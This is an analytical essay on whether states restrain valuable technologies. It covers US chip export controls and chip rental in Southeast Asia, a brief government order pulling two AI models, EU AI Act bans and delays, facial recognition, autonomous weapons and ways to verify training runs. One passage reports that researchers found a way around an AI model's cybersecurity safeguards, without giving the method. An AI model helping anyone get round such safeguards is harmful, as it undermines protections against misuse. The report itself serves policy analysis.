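A Chinese company that cannot buy an advanced chip may be able to rent one. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) notes that since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a license to obtain advanced chips wherever they operate. A Chinese firm therefore could not get around the controls by building its own data center in Malaysia, but it could pay to use one that someone else had built there. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centers in Southeast Asia and sold the computing time to Chinese technology companies.

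In November 2026 the government acted against this with a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Suppliers anywhere in the world now need a license for advanced chips that they know will go into a data center providing more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. Operators cannot avoid the limit by spreading the work over several linked sites, and operators already above it have 90 days from November 19 to get a license. The rule also requires licenses for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the government sees a high risk that chips will be passed on.

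The government was divided over whether to issue this rule. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says in its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told The Wall Street Journal that this arrangement was unprecedented and showed that Commerce had resisted "to the bitter end". The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had also complained that Commerce was blocking action on Megaspeed.

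### How much gets through

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centers abroad and another 7 percent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) reports these estimates and notes that the new rule's effect depends on enforcement. If the forecast was about right, renting would supply more than four times as much computing power as smuggling, and it was mostly legal until November. The two may overlap, since Megaspeed is also suspected of diverting chips to China, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

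Prices suggest that Chinese buyers want the chips badly. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan.

Such prices make it hard to deter smuggling by seizing goods. Suppose a smuggler can still buy H200 servers abroad for last year's price of 2 million yuan each, and customs officers seize half of them. The smuggler then spends 4 million yuan for each server that arrives and sells it for 6 million. *V* − *A* in the inequality has grown, so the government would have to raise *p* or *S*, for example by prosecuting more people, to get the same compliance as before.

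The Chinese companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that complies with the controls, with a combined list price above $35 billion. The controls therefore hurt both Nvidia and Chinese companies less than Nvidia's lost H200 and Blackwell sales would suggest.

China still seems to be short of computing power. Demand for AI there is surging, and AsiaOne notes that Chinese chips have yet to match Nvidia's H200. The chip controls may not be the only cause, since Chinese chipmakers might have lagged behind Nvidia even without them, and the United States also restricts chipmaking machines.

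Export controls on chips have not kept Chinese companies from building AI models close to the frontier. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 at coding. By keeping chips scarce, the controls may still limit how many customers a Chinese company can serve or how many experiments it can run.

### Beijing's own limits

The shortage is partly China's choice. After the United States began licensing H200s, the Chinese government restricted imports of them because it did not want its companies to depend on American technology. Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By August China was issuing its own import licenses case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case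 import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the United States had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

Reuters reported in November, in an article carried by AsiaOne, that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Chinese officials reportedly want companies to use the H200 to train models and Chinese chips to run them.

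A stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending October 25. If those sales had included the whole stockpile, each chip would have cost $4,000. A year earlier, the unofficial price was already more than $30,000 per chip, including its share of the server. Other companies may have supplied some of the stockpile, or the two anonymous sources for the figure may be wrong.

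On November 17 Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company had stopped shipping these chips to China. She did not give a reason or say whether the halt was permanent. Huang had resigned the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former Megaspeed executive. He returned soon afterward with Trump's support.

China's import limits are closer to self-restraint than anything the United States has done with chips, because the Chinese government is holding its own companies back from chips they badly want. But it accepts less computing power only for now, because it expects the guaranteed demand to help Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers catch up. It would have no reason to do this if it didn't want the capability.

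### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 12, 2026, the US government used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two AI models it had put on sale three days earlier, Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, and the order covered foreigners in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The law firm calls it the first known American export control on a particular frontier model.

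Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic replied that the method only unlocked routine defensive work that several weaker models could also do. If so, the order denied foreigners little they could not get elsewhere, though the government may have worried about what else the safeguards would let through.

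The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The Act allows the Commerce Department to inform a company by private letter that it needs a license for an activity that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department often sends chip companies these letters about particular customers in China, but it had never used one this broadly. Some people suspected that the government was singling out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had already called a supply chain risk.

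Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes a January 2025 regulation that would have required licenses to export the weights of some advanced closed models. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the regulation, and the November 2026 chip rule formally removed most of it, including the control on weights. The government thus gave up its general rule for models, although it has shown that it can stop an individual model by sending a letter.

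On June 26 the government let some American organizations use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Lutnick announced that "the controls in the June 12 letter are withdrawn", which supports Just Security's guess about the legal basis. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The company also promised to give the government early access to important new models and their safeguards, share what it learns about ways around those safeguards, set aside computing power for government testing, and help develop a voluntary industry standard.

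Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) notes that it was unclear exactly what persuaded officials to lift the restrictions. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick wanted to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean many different things.

The order lasted 18 days, while the controls on the best chips have lasted four years. The order cut off all of Fable's customers, in the United States and abroad, so much of the harm fell immediately on Americans. Its quick end fits the thesis, since the government lifted a restriction on a capability that its own citizens wanted. It also fits the government's stated purpose, because Anthropic had by then fixed the problem described in the report.

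### Is denial restraint at all?

The case against counting export controls as restraint is that the United States has given up none of its own computing power. The stated aim of the January rule is to preserve American "technological superiority", and its conditions put American buyers first. The controls burden Chinese companies, which had no say, and Nvidia, which lobbies for relief. Huang argues that American companies competing abroad help to hold back their Chinese rivals. A company isn't restraining itself when it obeys a rule it is trying to get rid of, and neither is a government when it handicaps a competitor. On this view, the controls are what the thesis predicts from a great power that prizes a technology.

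One argument on the other side is that the United States has given up export sales by one of its most important companies, along with some of the influence it gains when Chinese developers depend on American chips. The 25 percent tariff on a single quarter of licensed sales, $2.4 billion of chips, would be about $600 million if the import value was close to the sale price. The government therefore has a good deal to gain from the sales it restricts.

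The United States has also risked retaliation. In December 2024, after the Biden administration widened the chip controls, China banned exports to the United States of several minerals used in electronics, including gallium. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary low-purity gallium. It suspended the ban in late 2025 and extended the suspension on November 24, 2026, but a researcher at its Commerce Ministry said it still had "many options". Presidents of both parties have accepted this risk. Nvidia's lobbying helped make H200 sales to China possible, but it has not won permission to sell the best Blackwell chips there.

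The controls count against the general thesis, but not against Devereaux's version, which is about what great powers do with their own weapons. Chinese companies could use Blackwell chips immediately and offer very high prices for them, yet most of the supply still goes elsewhere. The controls have also kept a rich American company from making sales it wanted to make, which AI companies' voluntary promises have rarely done.

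How long this lasts depends on China's alternatives as well as on American resolve. If Huawei's chips catch up, *A* in the inequality will rise for Chinese buyers, and smuggling will be less profitable. The controls would then be easier to enforce, but the United States would have less reason to keep them, because Nvidia would lose customers and the controls would keep little from China.

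## Do laws ban only marginal uses of AI?

Export controls mostly burden foreigners and the companies that sell to them. A government can use its police and courts to enforce a domestic ban on a use of AI, so the ban could hold even if many people want what it covers. But Devereaux's version of the obsolescence thesis is about the powerful, and in domestic law the most powerful party is usually the government itself. A law that restrains a company is therefore weaker evidence against the thesis than a law that restrains the government's own police or army.

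### Eight banned practices

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and allows uses classified as high-risk under certain conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) list eight practices that Article 5 of the Act has prohibited since February 2, 2025. The first row below combines two of them.

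| Banned practice | Who used or sold it before | What remains legal |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm | Nobody openly | Ordinary persuasion |
| Social scoring | Some Chinese local governments; a few European welfare agencies used related risk scores | Scores that rely on relevant data and lead to proportionate treatment |
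| Predicting that someone will commit a crime from their profile or personality alone | Spanish and Dutch police used predictive systems, though not necessarily of this kind | Predictions that support a human assessment based on facts, and forecasts of where crime will happen |
| Building face databases by collecting photos indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras | Clearview AI, which sold searches to police | Databases from other sources, such as police photographs |
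| Inferring emotions at work or school | Sellers of software for call centers and job interviews | Medical and safety uses, and use by police and border guards |
| Sorting people by race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from their faces or bodies | Chinese companies tested software to recognize Uyghurs; there is little sign of a European market | Labeling lawfully acquired images, including for police |
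| Live facial recognition by police in public places | Police ran trials in Berlin and Nice | Three groups of exceptions |

Most of these practices had some users or sellers, so the EU did ban things that some people wanted. But those users and sellers lost little from the bans. European data protection authorities had already fined Clearview tens of millions of euros under older privacy law. Emotion recognition had a weak scientific basis, because people's faces do not reliably show what they feel, and Microsoft had begun withdrawing its version in 2022.

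EU governments narrowed the bans on AI practices they wanted to use. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) analyzes more than 100 documents from closed meetings of EU ambassadors. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool for the effective work of law enforcement", and Ireland, Czechia and Finland later argued against a complete ban. The regulation's final text allows predictive policing under human oversight. Denmark, the Netherlands, Portugal and Slovakia resisted extending the bans to law enforcement, and the ban on emotion recognition does not apply to police.

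### Live facial recognition

A live facial recognition system compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of people the police are looking for. In the 2023 negotiations, the European Parliament wanted to ban such systems entirely. The governments wanted to allow them for investigating any offense with a sentence of at least five years, according to Biometric Update's *Rights group says EU biometric surveillance still under debate*.

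The final Act prohibits police from using live facial recognition except for three purposes. They may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also use it to try to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to look for suspects in 16 kinds of crime if the maximum sentence is at least four years. A court or independent authority must approve each use, but in an emergency the police can start first and apply within 24 hours.

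France won a broader exemption for national security. In November 2022 its representative told the other governments that the exclusion of security and defense "must be maintained at all costs", and at least eight countries later supported the French position. Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police could use the exemption to watch a political protest. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, told Maggiore's team that the exemptions would matter little in practice, because national constitutions still protect people's rights.

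The remaining ban restricts something governments wanted. France, Italy, Hungary and four other countries asked for the exceptions to cover more crimes, and Maggiore and colleagues report that several states wanted to add dozens. Police still may not scan a shopping street for known pickpockets. A country must also pass its own law before its police can use the exceptions, so the ban remains complete in countries without such a law.

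Several European governments moved to use AI for real-time surveillance in 2026. In July, a committee of the German parliament approved a bill to let the federal police do so (The Munich Eye, *German Federal Police Granted Expanded Surveillance Powers with New Legislation*). Swedish police planned to use live facial recognition in Malmö that autumn (Gräsberg, 2026, *Då införs AI-ansiktsigenkänning i realtid*). By October, Italy had switched on a real-time facial recognition system (McConvey, 2026, *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk*).

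The ban also doesn't cover searches of recorded footage. After a robbery, a detective can take an image of the robber's face from security footage and compare it with a database. For many investigations this works about as well as live recognition, so live recognition is more useful mainly when the police need to find someone who is still nearby. The Act's exceptions cover many of those cases.

### One new ban and one delay

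In 2026 the EU added new bans to the AI Act while postponing its duties on high-risk systems. The bans cover AI-generated child sexual abuse material and "nudification", the use of AI to make realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The European Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its *AI Act* press release.

The EU banned nudification apps even though they had customers. According to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026), the ban followed worldwide outrage over images made by xAI's chatbot Grok, so a well-known product was involved as well as obscure apps. But an AI company can comply without giving up much. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability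 to generate images. They may sell a general image generator if it has adequate safeguards, such as filters and refusal training. The prohibited images would bring a large company little revenue and much bad publicity.

The ban takes away the whole business of a small app that sells only nudification. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the maximum is the lower of the two. An app with a yearly turnover of €3 million and a profit of €1 million would risk a fine of at most €210,000, about a fifth of its yearly profit. Regulators can also order an app off the market, which would cost it more, but an anonymous operator outside the EU may ignore both the order and the fine. The ban took effect only on December 2, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification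 apps starts applying*, 2026), so it is too early to know whether it will hold.

The postponed duties cover more valuable uses. The European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) lists employment, education, critical infrastructure, migration and border control among them. Providers of these systems will have to manage risks, keep records, test for accuracy and allow human oversight. These duties were to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2, 2027. For AI built into products such as elevators and toys, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The EU has also postponed the conditions on police searches of recorded footage, because they are part of the same chapter.

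Companies and governments had both asked for more time. Poland proposed a pause at a ministers' meeting on June 5, 2025, and Czechia wanted at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Helzer and Torres (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, strongly supported the Polish proposal. Euronews (2025) reported that a month after the meeting, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Philips, Siemens and Mistral, asked for a "two-year clock-stop". The EU granted 16 months for most high-risk uses and 12 for products.

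The EU's defense is that the technical standards were late. The Act requires companies to make their systems accurate and robust, and the standards are supposed to explain how to demonstrate that. Without them, a company could spend heavily on tests that regulators later rejected. Some countries had not yet chosen a regulator. Andrews, in *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear*, quotes Spain's digital minister, who distinguished the delay from deregulation: "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks". Kai Zenner, an aide to a German member of the European Parliament, said his office had warned during the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short.

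This defense is partly convincing. A ban on a practice needs less technical guidance than a duty to test a product, which would explain why the bans came first, whatever their commercial value. But the nudification ban also requires companies to judge whether their safeguards are "reasonable and adequate", and the EU applied it less than five months after publishing it. Arba Kokalari, one of the lawmakers in charge of the amendment, also gave an economic reason for the delay, telling Parliament that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act" so that companies could more easily build and stay in Europe. If the standards are ready by December 2027 and the EU still postpones the duties again, late standards will not explain that postponement.

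### American states and cities

California and New York have passed laws on frontier models that, according to Koonin's Hoover Institution paper *Regulating AI Development* (2026), impose transparency and safety obligations on developers. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but does not forbid them to build or sell any capability. An earlier California bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it regulated models by size instead of by how people used them. He signed the disclosure law a year later.

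The federal government has been even more reluctant to stop a release by law. In June 2026 President Trump issued an order creating a voluntary program for companies to share models with government evaluators. He specified that the order does not authorize mandatory licenses. Koonin reports that Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

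Some US cities have gone further than the EU and banned nearly all police use of facial recognition, including searches of recorded footage. San Francisco was the first, in 2019, and Boston and Portland, Oregon, followed in 2020. These bans are good evidence against the strong version of the thesis, because police departments wanted the technology and could easily buy it.

Some governments loosened their restrictions when crime rose. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for violent crimes in July 2022 after a sharp increase in murders. Virginia heavily restricted local police use of the technology in 2021 and loosened the rule a year later. In both cases the police had a stronger argument for the technology than when the restriction began, as the dynamic version would predict.

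The facial recognition bans in San Francisco, Boston and Portland were still in force in 2025, but such bans do not always stop the police. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also had a ban, had asked neighboring departments to run searches for them. A city's ban does not bind police in the next town, so its officers can get the same search there with little effort.

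### Autonomous weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's members met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. But the 128 members decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia objected. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war were enough.

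*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters of such rules gave way on the last night of the conference. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, but the changes between drafts show the retreat without any interpretation. At about 2 a.m., the draft included a proposal to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly rejected both phrases. By 3:30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. A group of experts now has until the end of 2028 to write the instrument, and governments will decide afterward whether it should be binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called this a "significant step forward".

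The consensus rule let two countries block a treaty that so many others wanted, but it doesn't explain why they wanted to block it. The same convention produced the ban on blinding lasers in 1995 under the same rule. One difference is that armies had little use for those lasers. Another is that relations between the great powers were much better in 1995, so Gray's paradox could also explain the different outcomes.

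Armies do want autonomy. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its fiscal 2026 budget. Much of this was for drones and boats that would still need a person's approval to attack, so the figure overstates spending on the weapons that a treaty might ban. Russia publishes nothing comparable. In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot, so a drone that can finish the attack by itself is much more useful than one that loses its target. The two may differ only in software, so a government could remove the human decision without visibly changing the weapon.

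China's position on autonomous weapons is roughly consistent with the thesis. In a 2022 working paper, China proposed prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, which it defined as lethal systems that, among other things, nobody can shut off once they have started and that kill indiscriminately. Hardly any commander would want such a weapon, so China could support this ban and still build nearly every autonomous weapon its army has a use for.

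Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the effort for a treaty. They could negotiate one elsewhere, as Canada did for landmines, but the countries with the most to give up would probably stay out. Until governments agree, the limits are those that armies set for themselves and those that individual suppliers set, such as Anthropic's refusal to let Claude control weapons without a human decision.

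### Who launches nuclear weapons

The United States and China have agreed on one limit. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and includes no way to verify compliance.

There is little sign that either president wanted anything else. The United States had already adopted the same policy in 2022. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine gives up personal control over the most dangerous decision a government can make, and risks a war caused by a software error. The main attraction of automating the decision is that it would guarantee retaliation if an enemy's first strike killed the leadership. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, but kept a human crew in it. In 2019 two American defense analysts proposed an automated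 system, arguing that faster missiles might leave a president too little time to respond, but the US government did not take up the idea.

The statement also leaves out the uses of AI that armed forces are more likely to want, such as detecting missile launches, analyzing intelligence and suggesting targets, which can influence a president's decision without replacing it. American and Chinese officials met again in May 2026 to discuss AI, but Kritski and Almeida (2026) judge in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that neither country is prepared to slow down, because each fears giving the other an advantage. The promise about nuclear launches may still be useful if it makes a future leader hesitate to automate them, but it is poor evidence that rivals will give up a capability they want.

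### Bans, conditions and disclosure

The laws fall into four groups, and the more valuable the capability, the less they usually demand.

| Type of law | Examples | Value of what it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nudification, social scoring, scraping faces | Low for most companies and governments |
| Ban with exceptions | Live facial recognition in the EU | High for police, who may still use it in serious cases |
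| Conditions | The EU's duties on AI for hiring, education and border control | High for companies and governments; the EU has postponed the duties |
| Disclosure | California's and New York's laws on frontier models | Very high, and the laws leave the capability on the market |

The American city bans are the main exception. They forbid a useful capability with few exemptions, and the government that passes the ban gives up the capability itself.

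A sensible legislature might produce the same pattern even if no one lobbied it, because a good law takes into account the value of what it restricts. AI that screens job applicants can discriminate, but it can also save employers a lot of work, so lawmakers have reason to regulate it instead of banning it. Nudification has almost no benefit to weigh against the harm.

Live facial recognition helps distinguish this explanation from the thesis, because the European Parliament had weighed the benefits and still wanted a complete ban. The exceptions came from governments whose police wanted the technology. Those governments could argue that they know more than Parliament about what the police need, but they were also deciding how far to restrict themselves.

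Koonin considers rules on particular uses of AI feasible, but thinks laws restricting the development of AI itself face the greatest difficulty. He argues that doctors, farmers and software developers would all lose from a limit on general progress, so no government could sustain one for long. Between countries, he writes, "nations comply when compliance is cheap and defect when it is not". This is close to the strong version of the thesis, but the INF Treaty is a counterexample for the years when both sides destroyed modern missiles. His domestic argument is harder to rebut from existing law, because the proposed American ban on superintelligence has not passed and no law yet in force stops a country's own developers from building a general capability they want.

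## How a capability that is still wanted could be restricted

Governments have sometimes changed a capability's value, contrary to the obsolescence thesis's assumption that they have to accept it. In the inequality *V* − *A* ≤ *pS* + *R* + *M*, a better substitute raises *A* and a good defense lowers *V*, so an actor gains less by breaking the restriction. Inspections, penalties, conditional agreements and professional disapproval raise the right side, so the actor stands to lose more.

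### Better substitutes

Refrigerators and spray cans once depended on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were cheap, stable and safe to breathe. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would damage the ozone layer. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, promised in newspaper advertisements to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed they were harmful. Like an AI company with a safety framework, DuPont judged for itself whether it was keeping its promise. It paid for research into substitutes but stopped around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely and customers would not pay more for a safer chemical.

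DuPont changed its position in 1986, a year after British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Both DuPont and an American industry group now supported worldwide limits on CFCs. The United States had already banned most CFC sprays in 1978, and American producers preferred a rule that also bound their foreign competitors. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which required them to halve CFC use by 1999. DuPont announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs entirely. Governments then agreed to end nearly all use in rich countries by 1996 and in poorer ones by 2010.

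Downs and colleagues called the Montreal Protocol shallow because states made most of their cuts before ratifying it. But companies were already investing in expectation of limits. When governments signed, the main substitutes for use in refrigerators were not yet on sale, and the treaty guaranteed a market for them. The restriction therefore helped make CFCs obsolete, whereas the thesis assumes that obsolescence comes first. It also helped that DuPont earned only about 2 percent of its revenue from CFCs and expected to sell the replacements.

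The legal scholar Matthijs Maas describes a similar idea for AI, differential technological development, in his survey for Verfassungsblog. It means speeding up defensive and safety technologies while slowing hazardous ones. For example, a government could fund systems that design drugs but cannot do AI research, so that hospitals and drug companies would lose less from a limit on general models.

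The main weakness of relying on substitutes is that many customers want generality itself. A refrigerator owner wants cold food and does not care which gas produces it, but a company that wants one model to do most of its office work has no use for a narrow model that designs drugs. A substitute that could do all that work might be as dangerous as the original.

### Defenses that make an attack worth less

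Gas masks made poison gas less useful without anyone having to give it up. Software patches do the same to methods of breaking into computers, because a flaw is of little use to an attacker once most of the targets have fixed it.

The 2017 WannaCry attack shows how much protection against cyberattacks depends on installing patches quickly. Microsoft released a patch in March for the flaw that WannaCry used, and computers with the patch were safe when the attack came in May. But it spread through hundreds of thousands of computers whose owners had not installed the patch, including many in British hospitals.

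Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest attempt so far to give defenders a head start with AI. It let them search for flaws before attackers had a similar model. Governments can also require the owners of important systems to defend them. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, describes a British bill that would bring data centers under cybersecurity rules and require firms to report serious attacks within 24 hours. In November an attack disrupted the department that pays British pensions and benefits, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham said the attackers had used AI tools. The government then promised to review whether the bill's rules should also cover its own services.

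Defenses may arrive too late, because a model now needs only hours to find a flaw, while a hospital may need weeks to test a patch on its equipment. Defense also doesn't reduce overall demand for hacking ability, because defenders need it too. And it works only for capabilities used against a target. A company that uses AI to speed up its own research is not attacking anyone, so its competitors have no defense that would make the capability less useful.

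### Detection and penalties

The Montreal Protocol also offers a precedent for detecting violations. In 2018, scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported that someone was making a banned CFC again. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government acted. The scientists could detect the production because the gas drifts around the world. An AI model leaves no such trace, so inspectors would have to monitor the equipment used to produce it.

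In the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. He finds that information is much harder to govern than physical things, and that effective controls mostly target physical things. In the 1960s President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten have ever had them, and South Africa dismantled its own. Inspectors who account for uranium and plutonium helped limit the spread, along with alliances and diplomatic pressure. Vermeer thinks a similar system could suit AI if dangerous models need great resources and equipment that outsiders can monitor.

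Advanced chips are the obvious equipment to monitor. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check large training runs in three steps:

1. Governments keep a register of advanced chips from the factory onward, so that nobody can collect a large number in secret.
2. Each chip occasionally saves a record of the model weights in its memory.
3. Inspectors pick some chips, ask the owner which training run produced the recorded weights, and rerun parts of it to see whether the account is true.

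Sampling reduces the work of inspection. Suppose a company declares a data center with 10,000 chips and secretly uses 500 of them for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 50 chips at random, they have about a 92 percent chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of catching the company. But if the company keeps those 500 chips in an undeclared warehouse, inspectors won't find them however many declared chips they check. The completeness of the register therefore matters more than the size of the sample, and smugglers have already moved many advanced chips out of sight.

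Today's chips were not built to keep these records. Repeating the same training on different hardware can also produce slightly different weights. Satellite images can reveal a large data center by its size and cooling equipment, but not whether it is being used to train a model or to answer customers' questions.

Even a perfect record of a training run would not show what the finished model can do. Fujimoto and Benz note that researchers are trying to break neural networks into components people can understand, but the methods do not yet give evidence that all experts would accept. A limit on the amount of computing is therefore much easier to verify than a limit on a capability. But as developers learn to get more from each chip, the same computing limit will allow more capable models, so it would need regular revision.

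Penalties are straightforward within a country, where the government can fine a company or jail its executives, but no court can punish a great power this way. Fujimoto and Benz describe one substitute, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues proposed in 2025. A state that tried to dominate through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. This would raise *S* without a treaty. But a state acting on bad intelligence might attack an ordinary data center, and the victim might retaliate with physical attacks as well as cyberattacks.

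### Agreements that bind only while rivals comply

When Britain, France and the Soviet Union ratified the Geneva Protocol against gas, each declared that it would not be bound toward any enemy that broke the protocol. These declarations kept *R* high, because a government that used gas first would lose its protection from gas. They also let a cautious government join without fear of being the only one to comply.

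Such a clause helps only after an agreement is in force. The heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic both said in early 2026 that they would favor slowing down if others did, according to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. But if each company waits for the others to slow down first, none of them will.

The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least 11 countries, accounting for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it restricted, had ratified it, so no country had to go first. It also restricted members' trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out less attractive. The INF Treaty had no comparable provision to put pressure on China, which was not a party. A pause on AI could copy both Montreal provisions, for example by taking effect when the owners of most of the world's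 advanced chips had signed and by cutting off chip sales to those that had not.

Reciprocity deters cheating only if the other side can retaliate later. President Donald Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that "whoever wins superintelligence wins", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). If he is right, a country that cheated and built superintelligence first would gain enormously and would not fear the end of the agreement, because its rivals could no longer retaliate. Governments would then have to detect a breach early enough to stop it, a more demanding standard than the missile treaties had to meet.

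### Professional norms

Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves by making certain work disreputable, which raises *M*. In July 1974 Paul Berg and other leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to stop some experiments that combined the DNA of different organisms, because a modified microbe might escape and cause disease. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

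The biologists very much wanted to use recombinant DNA, which soon became the basis of an industry. But their pause lasted only about seven months, and they knew that a meeting would review it. The community was small and mostly relied on public grants, so scientists who ignored the pause risked losing funding and their colleagues' support. Asilomar is good evidence that experts will delay valuable work, but it doesn't show that they will abandon it.

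The norm against making heritable edits to human embryos has lasted longer. An international summit in 2015 concluded that it would be irresponsible to use such editing to start a pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known something of his plans and had not stopped him. He seems to have expected admiration, so concern for his reputation may even have encouraged him.

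Other scientists condemned the experiment almost unanimously, and a Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison. No one has confirmed another such birth outside his project. In this respect the norm survived, with help from criminal law. But it has also been easy to keep, because most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have doctors screen their embryos instead, and editing offers little extra benefit for now. By 2025 American startups were raising money to work on embryo editing, so demand for it may soon grow.

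AI researchers tried something similar in March 2023, when more than 1,000 people signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of the most powerful systems for at least six months. No leading laboratory paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded an AI company the same year. Berg's group had promised to stop their own experiments, while most signatories of the letter were asking other people to stop. AI companies pay for their own research, so no grant agency can punish them. He's case also suggests that one determined person can make a norm fail.

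### Were the abandoned technologies valuable?

Maas's survey is the broadest attempt to show that restraint is more common than people think. He lists technologies that inventors or governments delayed, sometimes for centuries, and others that they deliberately dropped. Whether these cases count against the obsolescence thesis depends on how much they gave up. The last two columns below are judgments based on the general history of each case.

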